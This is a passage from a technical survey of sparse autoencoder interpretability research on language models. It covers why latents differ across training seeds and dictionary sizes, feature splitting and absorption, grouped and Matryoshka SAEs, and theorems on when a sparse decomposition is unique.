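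This is the same freedom to rotate that a linear layer has. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) therefore concludes that the natural unit is the subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin) rather than any set of directions inside it.

### How often a latent comes back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested whether this explains why seeds disagree. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. All saw the same billion tokens in the same order, and only their starting weights differed. For each latent in one SAE, they estimated a reappearance probability:

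p = number of other runs with a latent at similarity 0.7 or more ÷ 95

They call a latent stable if p is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. The average was about 0.75.

Gerasimov and colleagues describe most latents as recurring either in nearly every run or in almost none, but their figures suggest a less clean split, with 38% to 47% of latents in between. In one comparison, 52% were stable and 10% unstable. In another with the same model, layer and dictionary size, 45% were stable and 8% unstable. For the overall average to be 0.75, the middle group must average about 0.6.

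These results look better than the 42% of latents that Paulo and Belrose's two runs shared, but the matching rules differ. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose also test the encoder. Two latents that point the same way but respond to different texts can therefore pass the decoder test and fail the stricter one. One-to-one matching makes little difference here, since it produced almost the same matches as nearest-neighbour matching.

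With more training, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Raising k from 32 to 80 increased the share from 5% to 12%. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents (0.3%), but they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK at similar sparsity.

### What the unstable latents do

Gerasimov and colleagues removed some latents from the SAE's code and measured how much worse the reconstruction became, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when the damaged reconstruction was put back into it. Unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than makes up for the difference. Removing the unstable latents still barely changed the explained variance and had only a modest effect on prediction,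 while removing the stable ones did much more damage.

The unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling rather than meaning. A typical explanation for an unstable latent was "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", while a stable latent might respond to phrases such as "so as to". Among explanations that scored above 0.7 on detection, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 could distinguish the two kinds with 88% accuracy using the explanations alone, though the test set had only 100 examples.

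An analyst who trains one SAE will probably find most of what matters for reconstruction and prediction on ordinary text. But average reconstruction and prediction scores are weak evidence about rare properties, because a latent that is seldom active hardly affects them.

### The same region in every run

If unstable latents were noise, their directions should be scattered differently in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues first measured how many dimensions these directions fill, using the effective rank. They put the decoder directions in a matrix and computed its singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, which measure how much of the set lies along each of a series of perpendicular directions. With each singular value divided by their sum to give a share qᵢ,

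effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ)

Latents spread evenly over ten dimensions have an effective rank of 10. In equally large samples, the effective rank was about 450 to 500 for unstable latents (59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions) and about 620 for stable ones (80% to 81%).

They then took the main directions of the unstable set in one run and measured how much of another run's unstable set lay within the subspace they span. This subspace captured almost as much of the other run's unstable set as that run's own subspace did. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their decoder directions also worked nearly as well on other runs as on the run it was trained on (an F1 score of about 0.7). The unstable latents therefore occupy a similar region in each run, even though their individual directions change.

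However, a region of 450 dimensions is far larger than the plane in the example. It might contain hundreds of small planes and curves, but the effective rank can't show whether it does. A subspace this large also captures much of any set of directions by chance, since a random one with 450 of the 768 dimensions would contain about 59% of their squared length on average.

To check that shared planes can produce this pattern, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane, and each activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run. Latents for the other 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, but the runs agreed on the plane containing those features much more closely than chance would predict.

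The 20 directions in the plane were real features in this experiment, because Gerasimov and colleagues had put them there, whereas no direction on an evenly filled circle is more correct than another. Disagreement between seeds looks the same in both cases, so it can't show whether a subspace contains definite features that the SAE failed to find. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the 20 features by taking activations with only one unstable latent active, subtracting what the other latents explained, and clustering the remainders. But they had to know that there were 20 features to look for. They also acknowledge that shared subspaces may not account for every unstable latent in a real model.

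### Why SAEs break up curved concepts

*Structuring Sparsity* and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* model an activation vector as a sum of points on a few manifolds, meaning low-dimensional shapes such as circles. The usual model, in which each feature is a direction, is the special case where every shape is a ray.

The manifolds paper proves that a small, fixed group of latents can represent such a shape. Suppose the shape lies in a k-dimensional subspace spanned by k latents, and every pair of latents in the dictionary has a similarity below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a plane. If the reconstruction error is low, an ideal decoder then uses the same k latents for every point on the shape. But the theorem applies to an ideal search for the best code, not to the encoder that an SAE learns.

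Trained SAEs instead represented each shape with many overlapping latents, most of which covered only part of it. The researchers trained five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each known shape, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that improved the reconstruction most. The reconstruction kept improving well after they had added more latents than the number of dimensions the shape needs. On the curve for years, some latents responded to a decade and others to the last digit, becoming active every ten years. The paper suggests that SAEs trained from different seeds learn different latents because many such coverings are equally valid, though its main experiments compare designs rather than seeds.

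Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that some of this fragmentation is unavoidable. If a feature fills d dimensions at strength t and the SAE may use only k < d latents for it at once, keeping the error below ε takes at least

C × (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

latents, where C doesn't depend on ε. On the circle of days, with one latent allowed at a time, an error of at most 10% of the radius requires 16 directions and an error of 1% requires 158, even if each latent can also take negative values. With two allowed, two such directions are enough for a perfect reconstruction.

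They also prove that extra latents lower the L1 penalty even when the SAE already has enough to rebuild the feature exactly. A point of strength 1 halfway between two perpendicular latents needs 0.71 of each, a total of 1.41. A third latent on the diagonal reduces the total to 1. The proof assumes that the feature fills its subspace evenly and that the SAE finds the best code, and it doesn't cover TopK. The result may help explain why ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty looked stable in Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, since closely packed latents nearly always have a near match in another run.

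### Training groups instead of single latents

Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative, the subspace-aware SAE, divides its latents into groups of equal size. It measures each group's strength by the norm of its activation vector, keeps the few strongest groups, and lets every latent in them be active. A further penalty discourages groups from using more dimensions than necessary. In an idealized case with one feature that evenly fills a sphere in its subspace, they prove that the best solution uses a single group spanning exactly that subspace, though the directions within the group can vary.

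On GPT-2, they trained 4,096 groups of six, with 20 groups active per token, and compared them with ordinary SAEs of the same total size. To test whether a unit that detects weekdays also shows which weekday the text mentions, they trained a simple classifier on the activations of one group, or of up to six ordinary latents. Averaged over ten families of concepts, including months, colours and countries, the groups reached 86.2% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the best ordinary SAE. The groups were slightly worse at reconstruction, scoring 98.7% for next-token prediction against at least 99.6% for the ordinary SAEs, on a scale where the original activations score 100%.

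The groups averaged 83.2% for interpretability, compared with 86.3% to 88.4% for single latents in the ordinary SAEs. A judge scored each group as one unit, which counted as active when its overall contribution was strong. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a single description fits a group less well because the group combines several related values. The groups and the single latents come from separately trained dictionaries, so grouping may not be the only cause of the gap.

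The circle of days shows how grouping latents can by itself change a score. Dictionary A's 0° latent scores 0.67 with the description "Monday", because it is also active on Sunday and Tuesday. The whole plane scores 1.0 with the description "a day of the week". The latent also scores 1.0 if the explainer describes it as "Sunday to Tuesday", but no latent in dictionary B matches that description, while "a day of the week" describes the plane in both dictionaries. A subspace can therefore belong to the network even if the training run determines the latents inside it. In that case, a score per subspace can be more reproducible than a score per latent without being higher.

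### Grouping is another choice

An analyst who scores subspaces has to decide which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents that point in similar directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports that this fails to separate the latents for colours, days and temperature. It reports better results from grouping latents that are active together, after adjusting for how often each is active. The comparison used only nine latents, and the paper describes its method as unreliable because some latents respond to several shapes at once.

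An analyst who trains the groups directly still has to choose their size. One of Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 groups responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy separate regions within it. The group could count as one feature for time or as four.

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested how far groups depend on the seed. They used a method from *Structuring Sparsity* that also trains groups, and artificial data with 64 straight and 64 curved features. Across ten seeds, each straight feature and some of the curved ones were almost always recovered by a single group of three latents. Other curved features were recovered by one group in some runs, by two in others, and not at all in others. Changing the number of groups didn't prevent this, even when it matched the number of features. A single group sometimes covered two or three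 straight features, because it had three dimensions. A new selection rule, which stops overlapping groups from being active together, raised the share of curved features recovered well from 77% to 90%. So subspaces can depend on the seed too, though in these tests most did not.

Engels and colleagues test a grouping by checking whether it is reducible, meaning that some rotation, possibly with a shift, splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude could be an example of independent parts. The plane that contains the cat and car directions is reducible if no text mentions both, because rotating to those two axes leaves only one active at a time. No rotation splits the circle of days in either way. Every day that isn't on an axis has a nonzero value on both axes, and the values aren't independent, because a value of 1 on one axis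 means the other is 0. By this test, cats and cars are two features and the days of the week are one, regardless of the analyst's preference.

Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a group comes to each, and someone has to decide what counts as close enough. The circle of days stood out from typical groups on both measures, but Engels and colleagues computed those measures on a projection onto a plane, from a group their clustering had already picked out. The measurements also depend on which texts are used, because two properties that vary independently in one collection may be linked in another.

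## Training a larger dictionary on the same layer

An SAE with more latents can put more of them around the circle of days, so what an analyst finds there depends partly on the dictionary size. Larger dictionaries add latents for things that smaller ones miss, but they also change the existing latents. If a network had a definite list of features and a small dictionary contained only some of them, a larger dictionary should add the missing features and keep the others.

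### Four changes

| Change | Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| A new latent appears | No latent for certain chemical elements | A latent for each of them |
| A broad latent splits | One latent for base64 text | Separate latents for digits, letters and encoded plain text |
| A specific latent absorbs part of a general one | One latent for female words, including "Lily" | A latent for female words that is silent on "Lily", and a latent for "Lily" |
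| Separate latents merge | Three colour latents and three shape latents | Nine latents for combinations such as "blue square" |

The chemical elements example comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. A larger SAE had latents for particular elements that a smaller one lacked. Anthropic mentions a latent for lithium. Rarer concepts generally needed larger dictionaries.

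In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the MLP layer of a very small language model. The smallest had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In a larger dictionary, three latents took its place. One responded to digits, one to letters, and one to strings that encode ordinary text. Replacing a broad latent with narrower ones is called feature splitting.

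The base64 split reflects something the network does. The digit latent predicts nearly the same next tokens as the latent for other characters, but it doesn't predict another digit, because the tokenizer usually joins adjacent digits into one token. The network may still treat base64 as a single thing for other purposes.

Feature composition is the merging of separate latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a made-up network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary can describe every coloured shape with six latents, two of them active at a time, or with nine latents, one for each combination, and only one active at a time. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1, using nine latents reduces the total activation from 2 to 1.41, so an L1 penalty favours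 the nine. However, composition requires more latents, and ten colours and ten shapes would need 100 instead of 20.

It can be hard to tell whether a real latent is a compound of this kind. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of latents for the word "the", including one for "the" in physics text. The sparsity penalty may have merged a latent for "the" with one for physics. Or the network itself may represent the combination separately, because this lets it predict what follows "the" in physics text more sharply than adding two general predictions would. Bricken and colleagues think the second explanation is at least partly right.

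### Latents with holes

Absorption is easier to miss than splitting because the general latent remains and still looks interpretable. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it with a task that has clear answers, naming the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the letter from the model's activations, and compared the probes with the latents of Gemma Scope SAEs.

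One SAE had a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", although the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. Instead, a latent that responded to variants of the word "short" was active. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much of the S direction as the first latent usually did.

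Chanin and colleagues then removed the "short" latent's contribution from the model's activations. This reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other latent did. When they first took the S component out of the latent's direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. So the "short" latent carried the information that "short" starts with S.

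They also reproduced absorption with four perpendicular artificial features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature could occur only together with a more general one, the general feature's latent did not activate whenever the specific feature was present, and the direction of the specific feature's latent became the sum of the two feature directions. The SAE had one latent per feature in both cases, so choosing the right dictionary size doesn't prevent absorption.

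To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the latents for their first letter. They counted a case as absorption only if one other latent, containing part of the letter's direction, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. By this measure, absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The true rate is probably higher, because the measure misses cases where several latents share the absorbed part or where the letter's main latent is still weakly active.

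Some splitting is harmless by comparison. Another SAE had one latent for words beginning with a capital L and another for words beginning with a lowercase l, and an analyst could easily find and combine the two. But absorption leaves gaps that nobody can predict from the general latent's description. An analyst who uses such a latent to monitor a model for deception would miss the cases that more specific latents have absorbed.

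An explanation score is unlikely to reveal the gaps. Suppose a latent is active on every female word except "Lily", and the explainer describes it as "female words". The detection test includes a random sample of passages where the latent is inactive, and perhaps two in 100 of these mention Lily and no other female word. If the scorer gets only those passages wrong, the latent scores 0.99.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

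Leask and colleagues tested whether a larger dictionary contains new information or mostly repeats what a smaller one already represents. They trained eight SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 8, doubling the number of latents each time from 768 to 98,304. All eight used the same sparsity penalty weight and 300 million training tokens.

An analyst can add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measure the change in reconstruction error. Leask and colleagues call this stitching. If the error falls, the latent supplies something the smaller SAE was missing. If it rises, the smaller SAE probably already represents the same thing. For example, if an SAE perfectly reconstructs the activation for a text about cats with one cat latent at strength 5, adding a second cat latent at strength 5 doubles the reconstruction and creates a squared error of 25.

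Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues compared the direction of each latent in the larger SAE with that of every latent in the smaller one. They called a latent in the larger SAE novel if its highest cosine similarity was below 0.7, and a reconstruction latent otherwise. Adding novel latents tended to reduce the error, while reconstruction latents tended to increase it.

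Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smallest SAE did especially badly on text where this latent was active, which suggests that it had not captured the phrase at all. Between SAEs of the same size, only 6% of latents lacked a match. The difference in size therefore explains most of the new latents, at least in this model, where SAEs of this design have similar latents across seeds.

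Adding all the novel latents to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, while an SAE trained with twice as many latents had 18% less error. The rest of the improvement must come from changes to what the smaller SAE already represented.

Leask and colleagues could not simply add the reconstruction latents, so they swapped them in. They linked every pair of latents with a similarity above 0.7, which produced groups containing latents from both SAEs. They then replaced the smaller SAE's latents in each group with the larger SAE's. Almost every swap reduced the number of active latents. They could move step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping groups. Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, also found that many latents persist across dictionary sizes in the early layers of a small model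 trained on chemical structures.

Some latents in the larger SAE closely matched several latents in the smaller one, as a compound of them would. But the 0.7 cutoff identifies only the simplest compounds. An equal mixture of two perpendicular directions just passes, but an equal mixture of three fails, so it counts as novel even if the smaller SAE has all three parts. The cutoff also depends on the model. Leask and colleagues chose 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs after looking at the data, so a latent with a similarity of 0.5 is novel in GPT-2 but not in Gemma.

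### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues next asked whether latents in a large dictionary are made of simpler parts. They trained another SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their SAEs instead of on the network's activations. This meta-SAE had 2,304 entries, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to rebuild each direction.

The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions. If both the latents and the meta-latents pointed in random directions, the best four meta-latents would explain only about 5% of the variance in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The latents in a large dictionary therefore have a lot in common.

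The meta-SAE decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein, the best-known example, into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. It decomposed a latent for the Android operating system into ones for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

In a test of such decompositions, GPT-4o-mini was given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked to choose the latent's own description from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% by guessing. However, the four wrong options came from random latents, so the model could often find the answer from the general topic. The result shows that meta-latents are related to the latents they rebuild, but it doesn't show that the network uses those meta-latents as parts. For example, the Android latent may have a Californian component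 because Android and California often appear in the same texts.

The decomposition also leaves almost 45% of the variance unexplained, and some of that could be a part of the Einstein direction that is specific to Einstein. A network could represent Einstein as a separate feature and still place that feature near those for scientists and other famous people.

The meta-latents were similar to the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries trained directly on GPT-2's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest direction from an ordinary SAE of similar size and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. This supports their view that latents in larger SAEs are often compounds of latents in smaller ones. But the analyst also chooses the size of the meta-SAE, and a larger one could merge its own parts in the same way.

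### No size gives canonical units

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be divided further). The novel latents show that their smaller dictionaries are incomplete, and the meta-SAE suggests that many latents in the larger ones aren't atomic. They conclude that no single dictionary size is likely to give canonical units.

The largest dictionary may also be incomplete. The reconstruction error fell with every doubling, including the last, from 1.21 to 1.14. Some of this improvement probably comes from splitting and composition, so the falling error doesn't show how many features are still missing.

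They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task. In their tests, they used single latents to predict labelled properties such as the sentiment of a product review or the language of a text. Whether accuracy rose or fell as the dictionary grew depended on the property.

The study covers only two language models and no very large SAEs like those of Templeton and colleagues. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods neither find canonical units nor determine which dictionary size suits a task, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist. Bricken and colleagues had already suggested that there may be no correct number of features. Alternatively, a correct number may exist, and dictionaries of different sizes would show the same features at different resolutions.

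### Why training breaks up broad concepts

Dorrell showed that some of these changes follow from the training objective. He studied dictionaries that minimise reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, and assumed an encoder that always finds the best code. In such a dictionary, no latent can be active only when another latent is active. But a specific concept often occurs only alongside a more general one. For example, every text about labradors is also about dogs.

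Suppose the network adds a "dog" vector of length 1 to every dog text and a perpendicular "labrador" vector of length 1 when the dog is a labrador. A dictionary with one latent for each needs a total activation of 2 on a labrador text. If the labrador latent is tilted 10 degrees towards the dog direction, then at an activation of 1.02 it supplies the whole labrador vector and 0.18 of the dog vector, so the dog latent can drop to 0.82. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the total has fallen to 1.84. Further tilting lowers the total until, at 45 degrees, it reaches 1.41 and the dog latent is inactive on labrador texts, an effect called absorption.

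Independence between two properties counteracts this pressure. If the second property sometimes occurs without the first, tilting its latent toward the first would add an unwanted piece of the first property to the reconstructions for those texts. The first property's latent couldn't cancel that piece, because its activation can't be negative.

For two latents whose directions are separated by an angle θ, Dorrell's condition implies

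smallest value of (z/m − 1) ≤ −cos θ ≤ largest value of (z/m − 1)

where z is the second latent's activation, m is its average over all texts, and the smallest and largest values are taken over the texts on which the first latent is silent. (This form assumes that the second latent is silent on some texts.) If the labrador latent is silent whenever the dog latent is, then z = 0 on all these texts and both limits are −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two latents must have the same direction. The perpendicular cat and car latents have cos θ = 0 and satisfy the condition, because the car latent is sometimes silent and sometimes above its average on texts without cats.

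A dictionary can satisfy the condition by having one latent for each breed and none for dogs in general, which is splitting. It can also keep a dog latent that does not activate on labradors, which is absorption. Dorrell points out that absorption is a kind of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "dogs without a latent of their own".

The violations Dorrell found on data unlike the training text tended to involve such hierarchies. On French Wikipedia, for example, a GPT-2 SAE's latent for French loanwords in English was active throughout much of the text, and a latent for words like "as" was active only when the loanword latent was. The objective had prevented this pattern on the training data.

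Even independent properties can lose their separate latents if the dictionary is large enough. The earlier text about both cats and cars, x = (7, 1), needs a total activation of 10 with the cat and car latents, but a single latent pointing in its direction would need only 7.07, the length of the vector. A straight line is the shortest path to any point, so an L1 penalty favours giving each text its own latent if the dictionary has enough latents.

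With unlimited width, an optimal dictionary can therefore have one latent for every ray of data, meaning every direction from the learned offset in which activation vectors lie. Two texts share a latent only if they contain the same mixture at different strengths. Points very close to the offset need no latent, because the penalty for using one would exceed the error it removes. Such a dictionary would be little more than an index of the training texts. Dorrell finds no width short of this limit at which the dictionary would have found the network's features and would leave extra latents unused.

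A larger dictionary can divide the same concept in more ways, which may also help explain why larger dictionaries match less closely across seeds. Bricken and colleagues suggest that some latents have no counterpart in another run because the two runs split a concept differently.

The disappearance of a broad latent from a larger dictionary doesn't show that the network lacks the broad concept, because training would have split the concept up even if the network had it. The narrow latents can still contain the common part. Suppose a shared punctuation direction and three separate directions for commas, full stops and question marks are all perpendicular to one another. If the latent for each mark points halfway between the shared direction and its own, the average of the three latents has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the shared direction.

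Dorrell's argument doesn't show that the network has the broad concept either. An analyst needs separate evidence for that, such as Chanin and colleagues' probes and their tests of what the model does when part of a direction is missing. The condition also describes optimal dictionaries with an L1 penalty, and satisfying it doesn't guarantee that a dictionary is optimal. The proof doesn't cover TopK SAEs, although Chanin and colleagues found absorption in those too.

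### Keeping broad and narrow latents together

If the objective causes the splitting, a different objective might prevent it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. Their main SAE had 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 had to rebuild the activation vector on their own, then the first 6,144, then the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all of them. The main part of the training loss is the sum of the five errors:

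loss = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. Each latent has only one activation per token, and every reconstruction that includes the latent uses it. If a latent for female words is among the first 2,048 and the "Lily" latent comes later, the smallest dictionary has to rebuild texts about Lily without it. The general latent therefore has a reason to stay active on "Lily".

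In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one latent for female words, including the names Lily and Sue. In one with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer activated on either name, and the names had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had separate latents for the names, but its general latent for female words still activated on them.

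Bussmann and colleagues then compared their SAE with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active latents in both.

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Matryoshka SAEs were also better at isolating single concepts. When Bussmann and colleagues removed the latents for one class of text, the classifier for that class got worse, while those for other classes were less affected. On almost every measure, Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while other designs often got worse.

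The two designs had comparable explanation scores despite the tenfold difference in absorption, so an analyst who looked only at those scores would have had little reason to prefer the dictionary with fewer gaps.

The method doesn't produce canonical units. In a separate comparison, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance of the Matryoshka SAE's decoder directions, compared with 55% for an ordinary SAE of the same size, so its latents still had much in common. Training took about 50% longer. On models trained to play chess, the method showed no clear advantage, and it did somewhat worse when many latents were active. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee the same latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

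A Matryoshka SAE is designed to produce a hierarchy, so finding one in its latents is weak evidence that the network has that hierarchy. The analyst also has to choose several dictionary sizes instead of one. With three nested dictionaries instead of five, absorption increased and the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions better. With ten, absorption fell slightly, but the reconstructions preserved the predictions much worse and the explanation scores dropped sharply. Giving the larger dictionaries more weight in the loss also preserved the predictions better and increased absorption. Whether a broad concept keeps its own latent therefore depends partly on how the analyst weighs the small dictionaries against the full one.

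## When only one sparse decomposition fits

Leask and colleagues found no dictionary size that gave canonical units, but a network could still have a single correct dictionary that training fails to find. Mathematicians had already asked when only one dictionary fits the data. If each data point combines only a few of a dictionary's directions, then under certain conditions no other dictionary can build the same data just as well.

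### Why varied combinations fix the directions

Suppose a layer represents three topics, cats, cars and boats, each as a direction, and none of these directions is a linear combination of the other two. Every text mentions exactly two of the topics, at strengths that vary freely. The activations for texts about cats and cars then spread over part of one plane, and the activations for the other two pairs spread over parts of two other planes.

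Suppose a rival dictionary also has three latents and may use two per text. Its pairs of latents span at most three planes. Each of the layer's planes must be one of these, because a different plane would meet the layer's plane in at most a line, and a few lines can't cover an area. So the two sets of planes are the same. The cat direction is the line where the cat-and-car plane meets the cat-and-boat plane, and the rival's latents also lie where its planes meet. The rival therefore has the same three directions, perhaps in another order or at another scale.

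The argument fails if every strength is fixed at 1, because the data are then only three points. A dictionary with one latent through each point reconstructs them with a single active latent per text.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove the general version. They assume that each data vector is Aa, where the columns of A are m directions and the code a has at most k nonzero entries. Their main requirement, the spark condition, is that no two codes of this kind give the same vector:

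Aa₁ = Aa₂ only if a₁ = a₂

The earlier dictionary with two neuron latents and two topic latents violates this condition for k = 2 because it allows two exact codes for the text about cats and cars. If A meets the condition and the data contain enough varied combinations, any m directions that rebuild all the data with k-sparse codes must be the columns of A, up to order and scale, regardless of which algorithm found them.

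Hillar and Sommer show that k + 1 random examples of every possible set of k directions are enough for only one sparse decomposition to fit. That is nine texts for three topics taken two at a time, but more than 10⁸¹ for 4,096 latents with 32 active. Fewer may be enough, but no real collection of texts contains every combination. The theorem also assumes that the analyst has the right m and k and reconstructs the data exactly. None of these assumptions holds for an SAE on a language model.

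### A stable dictionary can have unstable codes

Inexact reconstruction calls for a stronger requirement, the restricted isometry condition:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sparse code z and some small δ. In plain words, the decoder D roughly preserves the length of a sparse code. The difference between two k-sparse codes has at most 2k nonzero entries, so if the condition holds for codes of that size, two very different codes can't have nearly the same reconstruction. Two latents 10 degrees apart break it. The code (1, −1) on them has a squared length of 2, but its reconstruction has a squared length of only 0.03.

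Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries allow several equally accurate codes. Their example has k perpendicular latents, plus two tilted ones that lie in the plane of the last two perpendicular latents. Any reconstruction can use either that perpendicular pair or the tilted pair. SAEs from different training runs could all learn exactly this dictionary and still activate different latents on the same text. Explanation scores depend on when a latent is active, so matching directions don't guarantee matching scores. But the researchers built this dictionary to fail, and it isn't evidence of how often trained SAEs resemble it.

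There are far too many possible sets of latents to check the isometry condition on all of them, so Nelson and colleagues require it only for the latents active on either of two randomly drawn inputs. Two SAEs that meet this weaker condition have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, up to order and sign, if they also reconstruct every input with a small error and activate their latents in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths. Any remaining difference goes to zero as the reconstruction error does.

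After the paper's acceptance, the team rewrote the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak. The repaired version requires the strengths of any k latents that are active together to spread over a region with volume, rather than along a few lines.

Their identifiable SAE (iSAE) changes the usual TopK design in two ways. It keeps the k activations with the largest absolute values, so one latent can represent two opposites. It also penalizes overlap between latents that are likely to be active together. Another variant computes the code in five steps instead of one, correcting it each time. The table compares pairs of runs with different seeds. "Same latents active" is the number of matched latents active in both runs, divided by the number active in either.

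| SAE | Artificial data: similarity of directions | Artificial data: same latents active | Pythia-160M: similarity of directions | Pythia-160M: same latents active | Pythia-160M: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| TopK by absolute value | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| iSAE | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| iSAE with five steps | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

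On artificial data made from 4,096 random directions, the five-step version recovers almost the same dictionary and codes every time. Ordinary TopK is at a disadvantage here because its latents can't represent the negative strengths in these data. On Pythia-160M, the five-step version has the best reconstruction but the worst agreement. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions, though they also consider that 4,096 latents may be too few. The error, about 15% of the squared length of the activations, is also far from the limit at which the theorem guarantees agreement. Or Pythia's activations may not be sparse sums of fixed directions, in which case there is no underlying dictionary to identify.

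### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the strongest case that a sparse decomposition belongs to the network. They assume that a true dictionary exists and work out what SAEs should then find.

Their postulate is that the vector f(x) a model computes for an input x is exactly

f(x) = Az(x)

Here A contains M directions of length 1, called atoms, and z(x) gives their strengths. At most K strengths are positive, and the rest are zero. A must also satisfy the lower half of the isometry condition, ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖, for a fixed γ > 0 and every v with at most 2K nonzero entries. So any 2K atoms are linearly independent, and no two are nearly parallel.

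Hillar and Sommer compared dictionaries with the same size and sparsity. Peng and colleagues let both vary. They assume that z is K-rich, meaning that for any K atoms, the combinations of strengths that occur don't fit inside finitely many subspaces of lower dimension. For two atoms, this means that the combinations don't all lie on a finite set of lines through the origin. Now consider any rival dictionary that meets the isometry condition and describes every input exactly. They prove that:

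- The rival needs at least K active latents on some input, however large it is.
- If the rival has fewer than M latents, it needs at least 2K on some input.
- If the rival has M latents and never uses more than K, it is the atomic dictionary in another order.

The simple case of deleting one atom shows where the doubling comes from. Any 2K atoms are independent, so rebuilding the deleted atom takes at least 2K of the others.

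### Colours, shapes and strengths

This theorem is relevant to the made-up network with three colours and three shapes. The right dictionary for that network is either six separate latents or nine compounds, depending on the strengths.

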